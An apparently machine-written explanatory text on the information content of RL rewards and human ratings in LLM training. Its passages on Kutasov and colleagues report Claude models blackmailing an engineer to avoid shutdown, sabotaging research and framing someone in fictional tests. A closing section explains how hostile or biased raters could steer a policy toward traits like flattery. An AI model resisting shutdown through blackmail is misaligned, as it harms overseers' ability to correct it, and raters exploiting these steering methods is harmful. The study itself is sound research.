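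Suppose the base policy answers in rhyme once in 1,000 outputs. The surprisal of that style is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. The first rhyming answer takes 1,000 samples on average, and 3,000 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. Training on that answer makes rhyme more common, so the next one takes fewer samples. If each success doubled the probability of rhyme, the policy would nearly always rhyme after ten successes and about 2,000 samples, half of them spent finding the first. Any particular rhyming answer may have a surprisal of hundreds of bits, but the rater accepts all rhyming answers, and together they make up one output in 1,000.

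Suppose the policy must give a specific eight-digit code that appears neither in its training text nor in the prompt. If all 100 million codes are equally likely, the policy needs 26.6 bits of information. That is less than three times what the style required, but the first correct guess takes 100 million samples on average. A rater who spent five seconds on each would need about 16 years without a break. Until the first correct guess, every rating is a thumbs-down that rules out one code and carries about 0.00000001 bits. The eight-digit secrets that GRPO failed to store in an adapter were of this kind. If the prompt contains the code, the policy can copy it and needs almost no further information.

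Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters. They trained models to produce a film quotation and passed only outputs that contained it exactly. To raise the starting probability, they first fine-tuned some copies of each model on a set of quotations, 20% of which were the target.

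| Model | Fine-tuned on the quotation first | Probability before pass/fail training | Price in bits | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 42.8% | 1.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | yes | 7.96% | 3.7 | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | no | 3.52% | 4.8 | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | no | 0.48% | 7.7 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | no | 0.31% | 8.3 | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | none in 10,000 samples | over 11 | none in 10,000 samples |

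Qwen3-8B could learn the quotation from pass/fail rewards only after it had seen the quotation as text. The table doesn't establish a probability below which training always fails, because a longer run would have sampled more outputs. Even Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for 40 steps before it learned.

### Bits per hour of training

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than next-token prediction, the method that produces a base model from ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each token of text can supply at most about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and a well-trained model predicts the next token well enough that the token supplies only about 3 bits.

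Reasoning models in 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem. A pass/fail reward can supply at most one bit per attempt, which at that length is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens. If text carries 3 bits per token, that is about 30,000 times what the reward supplies per token in a 10,000-token attempt, and about 3 million times what it supplies in a million-token attempt.

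Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token by dividing the size of GPT-4, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ tokens of training text. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation counts about 30 bits per parameter, while the memorisation experiments described earlier found about 3.6. At that rate, GPT-4 could hold only about 0.4 bits per token of training text, which is still thousands of times more than 0.0001 bits per token.

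Most pass/fail rewards carry less than one bit. If the policy passes with probability p, the reward carries at most H(p) bits, the entropy of the pass/fail outcome, while seeing the right answer supplies −log₂ p bits. The table compares these amounts for a single-token answer, where the policy guesses evenly among 100,000 tokens at the lower pass rate and between two at the higher.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from a pass/fail reward | GRPO groups of 16 with both passes and failures |
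|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | about 1 in 6,250 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | all but about 1 in 33,000 |

At the lower pass rate, the right answer supplies about 92,000 times as much information as the reward. In almost every group, all 16 answers fail, so GRPO learns nothing from them.

The reward can't carry more information than the right answer, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether the policy's answer passes. This holds even above a pass rate of one half, where H(p) is larger than −log₂ p. At 90%, for example, H(p) is 0.47 bits and −log₂ p is only 0.15. H(p) is an average over passes and failures, whereas −log₂ p applies only when the answer that the policy favours is right. If the policy's probabilities reflect its real uncertainty, seeing the right answer supplies the entropy of its predictions on average, which is never less than H(p).

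Developers can keep each reward close to one bit by choosing problems that the policy solves about half the time and moving to harder ones as it improves. This doesn't shorten the answers, so the number of bits per token stays low.

### What the bits are about

These counts treat all bits as equally useful. Most of the 3 bits in a token of ordinary text concern the writer's choice of words, while a pass/fail reward concerns only whether the output succeeds. A developer who wants correct answers may therefore gain more from a few hundred rewards than from far more bits about wording. This would explain why reinforcement learning can produce large gains within tens or hundreds of steps, which the count per token doesn't predict. Ord allows for this, and gives the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board as an example of low-value information.

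Much of the original argument holds despite this reply. Rewards carry few bits, so they can slightly correct a policy that already has most of the required skill, but they could not teach a policy a language from scratch. The base policy also has to succeed occasionally. If it doesn't, developers first need to train it on text that contains the missing behaviour, a stage they call mid-training.

Not every bit of reward reflects the skill the developer wants. If a policy guesses among four options, a quarter of its bad arguments will reach the right answer and pass.

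Ord expects the shortage of bits to make models narrower. Training text covers thousands of subjects that nobody selected, but rewards improve only the tasks that developers chose and closely related ones. This is a hypothesis about future models that Ord doesn't test in the essay.

### Selecting among the base model's options

If rewards make only a small correction, comparing a model before and after training should show it. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500. They had the base model write answers and recorded the trained model's top-ranked token at every position. The two models disagreed at 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's top token ranked about second in the base model on average, and was almost always in its top five. The base model was also more uncertain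 there, with 8 to 13 times as much entropy as elsewhere.

When Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's choice at every disagreement, accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. This was inevitable because both models always wrote their first choice, so the substitutions reproduced the trained model's own answers. A more informative test used the trained model's choice wherever the base model's entropy was high, without checking for disagreement. Accuracy matched the trained model's on one pair, came close on another and was higher on the other two. The base model's uncertainty therefore shows roughly where training matters, but the better choices in this test still came from the trained model.

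*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test with Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. A hybrid used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the trained and base models disagreed, which was about 4% of tokens, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The hybrid's answers could therefore differ from the trained model's.

| How the answers were written | Accuracy on one attempt |
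|---|---|
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5% |
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, taking the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Its answers all began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and forcing that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Naming one token out of 100,000 takes at most 17 bits, so the base model must already have contained most of what produced this improvement.

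Favouring the base model's most likely outputs was not enough to match the trained model. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that does this by raising the probabilities of whole outputs to the fourth power. On AIME, it did no better than always choosing the most likely next token. Training must therefore have added information about which of the likely options to choose.

The changes affect only 4% of tokens, but hybrid answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contains about 250 changed choices. The policy shift could therefore amount to hundreds of bits per answer. The rewards did not have to supply each choice separately, because one learned tendency can affect many tokens.

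#### A small adapter and 100 problems

Akgül and colleagues next tested how many weights this correction needs. They trained a rank-32 adapter to imitate the trained model's token probabilities on 100 randomly chosen problems. The adapter had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model and matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K for all four pairs.

This experiment doesn't show that 100 ratings are enough, because the trained model supplied probabilities for every token of its answers, which is far more information than one pass or failure per problem. The adapter was 0.27% of the model's size, but in a model with 7 billion parameters that is about 19 million parameters, enough to store tens of millions of bits at the rates measured for other adapters.

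A second experiment used only pass/fail results. The base model wrote 20 answers to each of 150 problems, and the researchers kept 50 problems that had both right and wrong answers. They then trained an adapter on the 1,000 answers to those problems. Where the base model was uncertain about the next token, training made tokens from right answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely. At other tokens, a penalty kept the policy close to the base model.

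The 3,000 results carry at most 3,000 bits, plus a little from the extra problems used to choose settings. On MATH-500, the method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 29.8% to 50.2%. Two published versions of this model, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, scored 49.6% and 43.6%. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 70.6%, while its published versions scored 65.6% and 73.2%. Training the 7B model cost about $5, compared with an estimated $600 and $6,300 for the published versions.

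Akgül and colleagues say the method uses no reinforcement learning, but it weights answers with the same formula as GRPO. The saving comes from using a small set of answers, written once before training, and from concentrating on uncertain tokens. The results are good evidence that ordinary training collects many more rewards than it needs for gains of this size.

When the researchers trained only on the right answers, the 1.5B model reached 39.8%. About half of the gain therefore came from the failures. SFT on a policy's successful outputs discards the failures, which may partly explain why it does worse than policy gradients.

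Low starting scores make the gains hard to interpret here too. Akgül and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored 51.4% on MATH-500 before training and 66.0% after their method. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.8% for what appears to be the same base model without any training. Part of the gain may have come from correcting settings or answer format, which would need few bits but would not improve reasoning.

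### The base-likelihood theorem

The two examples at the start of this section suggest that the number of ratings grows with 1/α, not with the number of bits needed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove this for a simplified language model. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer of N tokens, and each token is one of k possibilities. The policy scores tokens by a weighted sum of fixed features. With the right weights, the correct token always scores at least γ higher than any other. An answer passes only if every token is correct.

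If the base policy gives the correct answer a probability of at least α, a form of policy gradient can reduce the error to ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

ratings, ignoring logarithms. No method can do much better in the worst case. A base policy that guesses evenly has α = 1/kᴺ, so the number of ratings grows exponentially with the length of the answer. For an eight-digit code, 1/α is 10⁸.

Since α differs between prompts, the paper defines the likelihood quantile Q(ε). Roughly, the correct answer has a probability of at least Q(ε) under the base model on all but a share ε of prompts. The number of ratings needed to bring the overall error below ε grows in proportion to 1/Q(ε).

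Suppose the base policy gives the correct answer with probability 1/4 on 90% of prompts and one in 100 million on the rest. Policy gradients can quickly reduce the error to about 10%, but reducing it further may take hundreds of millions of ratings. This problem can't be detected from the base policy's average accuracy of 22.5%, because a policy with 22.5% accuracy on every prompt would have the same average without the problem.

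Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, pretraining a base model to answer hard prompts correctly noticeably more often than chance takes about as many correct examples as training it to solve them outright.

A small simulation used answers of 128 tokens and 32 types of prompt. For four of the types, the policy initially gave the correct answer a probability below 10⁻¹², which corresponds to about 40 bits or more. Training with pass/fail rewards sampled about 4 million answers and did not improve the policy on any of the four.

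A reward after every token removes the exponential growth in the number of guesses. The learner can try digits until the first one is right and then move on to the second, so an eight-digit code takes about 80 guesses instead of 100 million. The learner still needs 26.6 bits, but it can now get them in eight steps of 3.3 bits, and the waiting times add up instead of multiplying. In the theorem, Nk replaces kᴺ. The simulated policy also improved on the four hardest types of prompt when it received these rewards.

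Most real tasks are probably easier than the theorem implies. Many tasks have more than one acceptable answer, and what a policy learns from easy prompts can make the answers to harder prompts more likely. The lower bound covers the worst case, in which neither of these helps.

### Behaviour that the base model did not show

Researchers often test whether training added new abilities by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 256 attempts per AIME problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once and the trained model 61.4%, although the trained model was almost twice as accurate on a single attempt. This fits the view that training mainly selects among answers the base model can already produce.

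The hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems. Chance could readily explain its lead over the base model, but not its lead over the trained model. The trained model's choices may therefore be useful on more problems than it can solve alone, because training also made its answers less varied. Zhang and colleagues don't treat this as proof of new reasoning, since the hybrid draws on two models and 256 attempts cannot cover everything a base model might write.

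Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence of a new ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language of their own, which no model could have seen in training. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, and pass/fail training from that starting point made no progress.

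Training then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the policy still almost never wrote a fully correct program. At that point, the reward was switched to pass/fail. The policy made little visible progress for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose from below 1% to nearly 100%.

The 12,800 failed attempts suggest that the original success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000, equivalent to more than 12 bits, but they don't show that it was zero. The first stage of training made successes common enough for the second stage's pass/fail rewards to reinforce, and the second stage made the behaviour reliable. Each step of the second stage sampled 768 programs, so if the first stage raised the success rate even to 0.01%, the 450 steps would have included about 35 successes.

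Clay and colleagues found a similar effect on one AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. Pass/fail training raised this to 10.2%. When a language-model judge also gave credit for reaching any of five parts of the solution, the rate rose to 92.2%. A 3.9% success rate corresponds to 4.7 bits of surprisal, almost the same as for the quotation that Qwen2-7B learned from pass/fail rewards alone, so the starting success rate is not the only thing that determines whether training succeeds. The model was trained and tested on the same problem, and the five parts came from someone who knew the solution, so the judge's scores supplied information that a pass/fail reward lacks.

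Partial credit seems to help less when the policy already succeeds sometimes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early training but did not improve final performance. Policies trained with this reward learned to solve nearly the same tasks as those trained with a binary reward.

Changing the order of training problems can also help, even without partial credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on problems near the limit of a model's ability often improved results at both small and large numbers of attempts, up to 256. But some of the differences are tiny. On AIME 2024, one Qwen model solved 50.0% of problems within 256 attempts after this training and 46.7% after ordinary pass/fail training, a difference of one problem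 out of 30.

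## What overseers can and cannot specify with ratings

A rater who can only judge what the policy happens to write may wait a very long time for the right output. An overseer who already knows the target can write the outputs as well as label them, so a few ratings can be enough to specify even a target that takes many bits to describe.

### Teaching with chosen examples

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study a helpful teacher who picks examples and labels them correctly. Given a set of candidates, a teaching sequence for one of them is a list of labelled examples that fits that candidate and no other. The set's teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the candidate that is hardest to teach.

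Suppose again that a rater approves answers up to a certain length, with 1,000 possible cut-offs. If the cut-off is 612 words, the teacher can specify it with two examples, a 612-word answer with a thumbs-up and a 613-word answer with a thumbs-down, because no other cut-off fits both labels. Two examples would still be enough with a billion possible cut-offs, whereas a learner searching among N cut-offs needs log₂ N ratings, or about 30 for a billion. In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, Zhu (2012) uses a similar cut-off to argue that teaching needs a different theory from learning.

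Two binary ratings can seem to convey 10 bits, as they do here, because the limit of one bit per rating is an average and applies when whoever picks the question doesn't know the answer. A learner that considered all 1,000 cut-offs equally likely would have given this pair of labels a probability of 1 in 1,000, a surprisal of 10 bits. Any other two neighbouring lengths would have received matching labels, which would have ruled out far fewer cut-offs on average. The teacher knows where the labels change and conveys this by choosing the lengths on either side of the change.

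A teacher and a learner could also agree on a code, such as using the length of the first example as the cut-off. Goldman and Kearns exclude such codes by requiring that the examples work for every learner that considers only targets consistent with the labels, so the learner doesn't need to know that the teacher is being helpful.

Teaching also saves many ratings when the target combines several features. Suppose an answer is acceptable if it has every required feature, and any subset of 20 features could be required. A searching learner needs 20 correct ratings to find the subset. If three features are required, a teacher needs only four examples. The first is an accepted answer with those three features and none of the other 17, which shows that nothing else is required. The other three are rejected answers that each lack a different one of the three features but otherwise match the first.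 If the target is instead an acceptable range for each of d features, 2 + 2d examples are enough. With 10 features, each measured in 1,000 steps, 22 examples specify a target of about 189 bits.

Some targets remain hard to teach. A searching learner needed about 500 ratings to identify the policy that must refuse one topic out of 1,000, while a teacher needs only one example, a rejected answer on the forbidden topic. But if it is also possible that no topic is forbidden, the teacher can establish that none is only by showing an accepted answer on all 1,000 topics. Adding this one candidate policy raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 1,000. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension is as large as it can be, removing one candidate brings it down to 1.

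They find a similar problem with targets that accept an answer if it meets any one of several sets of conditions. Examples can show that another set is needed, but not that the list is complete, so the learner must know the number of sets beforehand. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proves that for formulas combining features with "and" and "or", the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, even if the formulas are fairly short.

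An overseer who writes the prompts and outputs is in the teacher's position, but only if they know where the boundary lies. Someone who recognises a good backflip may be unable to construct two clips on either side of "good enough". The overseer also doesn't know which candidates a neural network is considering. A 613-word answer contains a word that the 612-word answer lacks, and the network might attribute the rejection to that word. Ruling out such alternatives takes more examples, and the teaching dimension counts only the alternatives that someone has listed. Finally, one wrong label can lead the learner to the wrong target, and people make the most mistakes near a boundary. (Hostile raters can use the same freedom to choose examples, as the next section explains.)

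### How a reward model extends a few judgements

Most developers use a reward model to extend a limited number of ratings instead of writing every example themselves. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning human judgements into "a reusable evaluator".

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 10,000 comparisons and uses it to score 10 million outputs. At 0.36 bits per comparison, the ratings carry at most 3,600 bits about what the raters want. The 10 million scores also carry no more than 3,600 bits about it, by the data-processing inequality.

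The scores are useful because the reward model starts with a prior, a set of expectations that comes mostly from its base model. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 1,024 possible tastes, each of which ranks every possible output. Ten bits are enough to identify one taste, and the reward model can then rank all 10 million outputs. If the raters' real taste is among the 1,024, every ranking is correct. Otherwise, the reward model learns the closest match and repeats the same mistakes across millions of outputs.

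*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes this process as a network in which every possible answer is a node. Links connect answers that someone has compared or that the base model treats as similar. To compare two unrated answers, the reward model in effect follows a path between them. The path might run from the first answer to a similar one that has been rated, then to the answer it was rated against, and then to the second unrated answer. Each link adds some uncertainty. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty shrinks to zero for every pair as ratings accumulate, a policy trained with a suitable penalty approaches the behaviour that the raters' preferences imply. The proof assumes that raters report how strongly they prefer an answer, with errors that average out to zero.

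How developers generate the answers affects how well these paths connect. The policy usually writes each answer to a prompt independently. Qiu and colleagues had it write a tree of answers instead, where many answers share an opening and then branch. They prove that, for varied tasks with few ratings, this can reduce the uncertainty by a factor of up to log n / log log n, where n is the number of ratings. For 20,000 ratings the factor is about 4, ignoring constants. Independent answers do better on the same tasks if the similarity links add almost no uncertainty.

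The experiments covered conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics, with about 20,000 pairs of each type per task. Policies trained with the tree-based reward models won 65% of comparisons against policies trained with the usual kind, ranging from 58% for summaries to 74% for conversation. Both methods used the same number of labels, so the gain did not come from a higher limit on label entropy. The trees also gave raters about a fifth less text to read, because they could skip the shared openings.

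The gain may be partly because answers with the same opening differ in fewer ways, which leaves fewer possible explanations for why one of them won. But GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the experiment shows only that the trees conveyed GPT-4's preferences better. The gain could be smaller if people did the labeling and judging.

### Rewards that fit the same ratings

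Collecting more ratings cannot settle some questions about the target. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and raters usually compare answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to a reward model's score for every answer to one prompt would therefore not change its predictions for those comparisons.

Suppose raters compare replies to calm customers only with each other, and replies to angry customers only with each other. A reward model that gives every reply to an angry customer five extra points fits these ratings as well as one that doesn't. The extra points do no harm if the policy is trained on one answer at a time, but they can if the policy influences which prompt comes next. A policy trained to maximise its total score over a conversation could then learn to make customers angry. Ratings of whole conversations would distinguish the two reward models.

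Error-free ratings specify even less, since they show only the order of the scores, as the section on dueling bandits explained. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for three outputs lead to the same choices as scores of 0, 1 and 10. If the base policy produces each output equally often and the penalty has strength 1, the best policy produces the top output 67% of the time under the first set of scores and 99.98% of the time under the second.

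Ratings also don't specify what a policy does on prompts that nobody rates. Suppose two policies answer medical questions in English and Swahili, but the raters read only English. Both policies give the same accurate answers in English, but in Swahili one is just as accurate and the other makes up its answers. They earn identical ratings, so even a million ratings carry zero bits about which policy the developer has. If there are ten kinds of unrated prompt and two possible behaviours on each, 1,024 policies earn the same ratings, and the overseer needs 10 more bits to identify the right one. The base policy and the training method determine which of these policies the developer gets.

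Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a gap of this kind. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of the models' training in good behaviour had used ordinary chats, but in the tests they acted on their own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training didn't cover such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned from their original training text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

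Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the training chats narrowed the gap. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were no use for answering them. Even so, behaviour in the tests improved somewhat faster than with the original chats alone.

Even on rated prompts, a reward model can rely on the wrong feature. Miao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *InfoRM* that even a large set of ratings can fit several reward models. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a reward for length may explain the ratings nearly as well as a reward for quality. In a simulation, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they trained a policy against an ordinary small reward model, the policy's score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model eventually fell.

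Their remedy limits what the reward model can retain about the answers. It maximises

I(S; Y) − λ I(X; S | Y)

where X is the answers, Y is the rating, S is the reward model's internal summary of the answers, and λ sets the strength of the limit. The first term favours information that predicts the rating, and the second penalises information about the answers that doesn't. With this method, both scores rose together in the simulation, even after the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels.

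The method removes details that don't help predict the ratings, but it can't separate length from quality if both predict the ratings equally well. To separate them, an overseer needs ratings of good short answers and bad long ones. A random sample may contain very few of these, but a teacher could write them deliberately.

### Flaws that raters cannot see

Suppose one answer makes a sound argument and another cites a source that doesn't exist. Raters who look up the source always choose the sound answer. Those who don't look it up choose the other answer 60% of the time, because it seems better supported.

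| Raters who check the source | Comparisons that the sound answer wins | Result of unlimited ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 43% | The learner prefers invented sources |
| 1 in 6 | 50% | The learner has no preference |
| 1 in 2 | 70% | The learner prefers sound answers |
| All | 100% | The learner prefers sound answers |

If few raters check, an overseer with a limited budget would do better to pay for fewer ratings and more checking. Recording which raters checked would also help, because the learner could then give their ratings more weight.

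A policy's work becomes harder to check as its tasks become harder. Yang and colleagues note that once tasks approach or exceed the difficulty experts can handle, raters may need help from AI models to find errors. That help introduces a new source of mistakes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) cite an argument that using AI systems for research could be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement would let the systems' errors through. For their own experiments, they chose problems on which public benchmarks, rather than people, could measure success.

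Raters can sometimes find a hidden flaw by reading a model's written reasoning, but this method may become less reliable. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Raters with different aims

Perfectly accurate raters can still want different things. In the earlier example, where 84% of people prefer short answers and 16% prefer long ones, ratings can measure these shares as precisely as we like, but they do not determine what the policy should do about the disagreement.

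| Rule for the policy | Majority gets what it prefers | Minority gets what it prefers | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the majority | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Match the shares in the population | 84% | 16% | 73% |
| Do as well as possible for the worse-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Find out what each user prefers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last rule is best if the policy can ask users for their preferences or infer them from the conversation. When it can't, the overseer has to choose between the other rules on some basis other than the ratings.

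In ordinary training, developers often make this choice by accident when they set the strength of the penalty for leaving the base policy. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these ratings scores short answers 1.66 points higher than long ones. If the base policy writes both equally often, a penalty of strength 1 produces short answers 84% of the time, which matches the share of the population that prefers them. A penalty of strength 0.5 raises this to 96.5%, and at 0.1 only about one answer in 16 million is long. A developer who weakens the penalty to get better answers may therefore also remove the long answers that the minority wanted.

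*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examines MaxMin-RLHF, an existing method that trains a separate reward model for each group and maximises the reward of the group that gets least. In a test on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the raters before it did roughly as well as the majority. Smaller minorities provided too few ratings for the method to learn their preferences accurately.

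Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a common set of features from everyone's ratings and use each group's own ratings only to estimate how much weight that group gives each feature. This improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The theory assumes the developer knows each rater's group.

### Ratings compared with written instructions

An overseer can also describe the target in words. The instruction "Never write more than 612 words, in any language, and treat no topic as forbidden" has about 20 tokens, or about 60 bits at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token of ordinary text. Conveying 60 bits would take at least 167 ratings at 0.36 bits each, or 375 at 0.16 bits each.

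Many of those 60 bits concern the wording, since the overseer could have phrased the same instruction differently. If all the alternatives are equally likely, the instruction contains about 21 bits about the target. The number picks one of 1,000 cut-offs, which takes 10 bits. Specifying whether the limit applies in every language takes one more bit. The last phrase picks one of 1,000 topics to forbid, or none, which takes another 10.

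The number of bits understates the advantage of text here, because a sentence can describe all outputs at once, including those nobody will ever check, while a rating directly concerns only the outputs the rater sees. Even a perfect teacher would need 1,000 examples to show that no topic is forbidden, and raters who read only English could never show that the limit applies in Swahili.

A written instruction works only if the policy already connects the words with the right behaviour. "Be honest" is two or three tokens long and can carry at most about 50 bits, so most of its meaning has to come from the base model. If the base model associates "honest" with different behaviour than the overseer intends, the instruction alone won't correct it. Ratings are better suited to qualities that people recognise but find hard to describe, such as the elegance of a backflip.

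#### Training on reasons and principles

A policy can also understand a principle without following it. Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of training text changed Claude Sonnet 4's behavior. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training text | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
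|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| An AI declines similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI declines and discusses its ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More text of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI declined the temptation in every example behind the second, third and fourth rows, so a binary label for good behaviour would have been the same for all of them. Yet adding reasons to the answers cut misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%. The difference persisted when the researchers used 8,000 examples from each dataset, so it did not depend on the number of examples. Selecting examples with a reward model from their usual training on ratings worked even less well than checking that the AI had declined, probably because the reward model was inaccurate in such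 situations.

The advice data matched the largest dataset with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, even though the person, not the AI, faced the dilemma. It also led to the best overall result on a broader set of automated audits, where training on test-like examples helped little. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

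These experiments compare different kinds of text, so they don't measure how many ratings would have had the same effect. However, Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. The results suggest that a verdict on each action doesn't fully specify which principle the policy should learn, and that written reasons can help specify it.

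Principles can improve a model's behavior even without examples of the desired conversation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in one test, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

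Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly that documents can determine what later training leaves unspecified. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned the models to follow it. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications.

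It is less clear how far such training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and they don't fully understand why the documents help. In December 2026, seven months after their results, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because training can work well on several unfamiliar tests and still fail in other situations. But Lindsey's statement is a reason not to assume that a model will follow a written principle in every situation the wording covers.

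Ratings can help check whether a policy follows a principle, which often takes far fewer ratings than specifying the behaviour would. If a policy behaves well in 300 randomly chosen cases of one kind, an overseer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than 1% of such cases, however many bits the principle contains. The estimate covers only situations like those in the sample and failures that the raters can detect.

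## How biased or hostile raters can steer a policy

Instilling one unwanted behaviour may take far fewer ratings than specifying everything a policy should do. Suppose an overseer wants to set 1,000 independent yes-or-no behaviours correctly, which takes 1,000 bits, while a hostile rater wants to instil one of 1,024 candidate traits, which takes 10 bits. If 10,000 comparisons carry up to 3,600 bits, the hostile rater needs less than 0.3% of that capacity.

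This asymmetry argument is based on the number of bits needed to specify a trait, but a hostile rater may also have to outweigh everyone else's labels. If a share p of honest labels favour the better of two behaviours, and hostile labels always favour the other, then most labels favour the worse behaviour when more than 1 − 1/(2p) of all labels are hostile.

| Honest preference | Hostile share that reverses the majority |
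|---|---|
| 84 to 16 | 40% |
| 60 to 40 | 17% |
| 51 to 49 | 2% |

If only hostile raters rate a behaviour, no other labels counteract theirs. Their advantage is therefore large for behaviours that honest raters never see or hardly care about, and much smaller for those on which honest raters agree. Changing one known trait takes few bits, whether a hostile rater is steering it or an overseer is correcting it, so the hostile rater's main advantage is knowing which trait to work on.

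### A slight bias over 10,000 labels

A rater can promote a trait without rating an example of it. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers about cooking, and one answer in each pair contains a phrase that the network happens to associate with flattery. An unbiased rater picks that answer half the time, and a biased one picks it 52% of the time. Each label carries about 0.0012 bits about the bias, so all 10,000 carry at most 12 bits.

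The answers with the phrase win about 5,200 comparisons and lose 4,800. This lead of 400 is four times the typical lead from chance alone. Suppose each win raises the natural logarithm of the odds of flattery by 0.01, and each loss lowers it by 0.01. The net change is 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55. A policy that flattered in 1% of its answers would then flatter in 36%. Yet a sample of 100 labels would split, on average, about 52 to 48, which looks like chance.

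If the policy had flattered only once in a million answers, the same labels would raise the rate to about one in 18,000, so the trait's surprisal under the base policy matters here too. The network must also already link the trait to something that varies between the rated answers, or the labels would teach only the turn of phrase.

The lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) explain why these links might be common. In their model, a vector of roughly 10,000 numbers represents each instruction, and another represents each pair of a prompt and an answer. The product of the two vectors approximates the log-probability of the answer under that instruction. An instruction to love owls moves the model in one direction, and training moves it in the direction of the sum of the examples' vectors. If many examples point slightly towards the owl direction, these small effects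 add up. Syla and Li conclude that such training amplifies tendencies the model already has. Their explanation assumes, as a working hypothesis, that training mostly moves the model's default position and leaves the other vectors in place.

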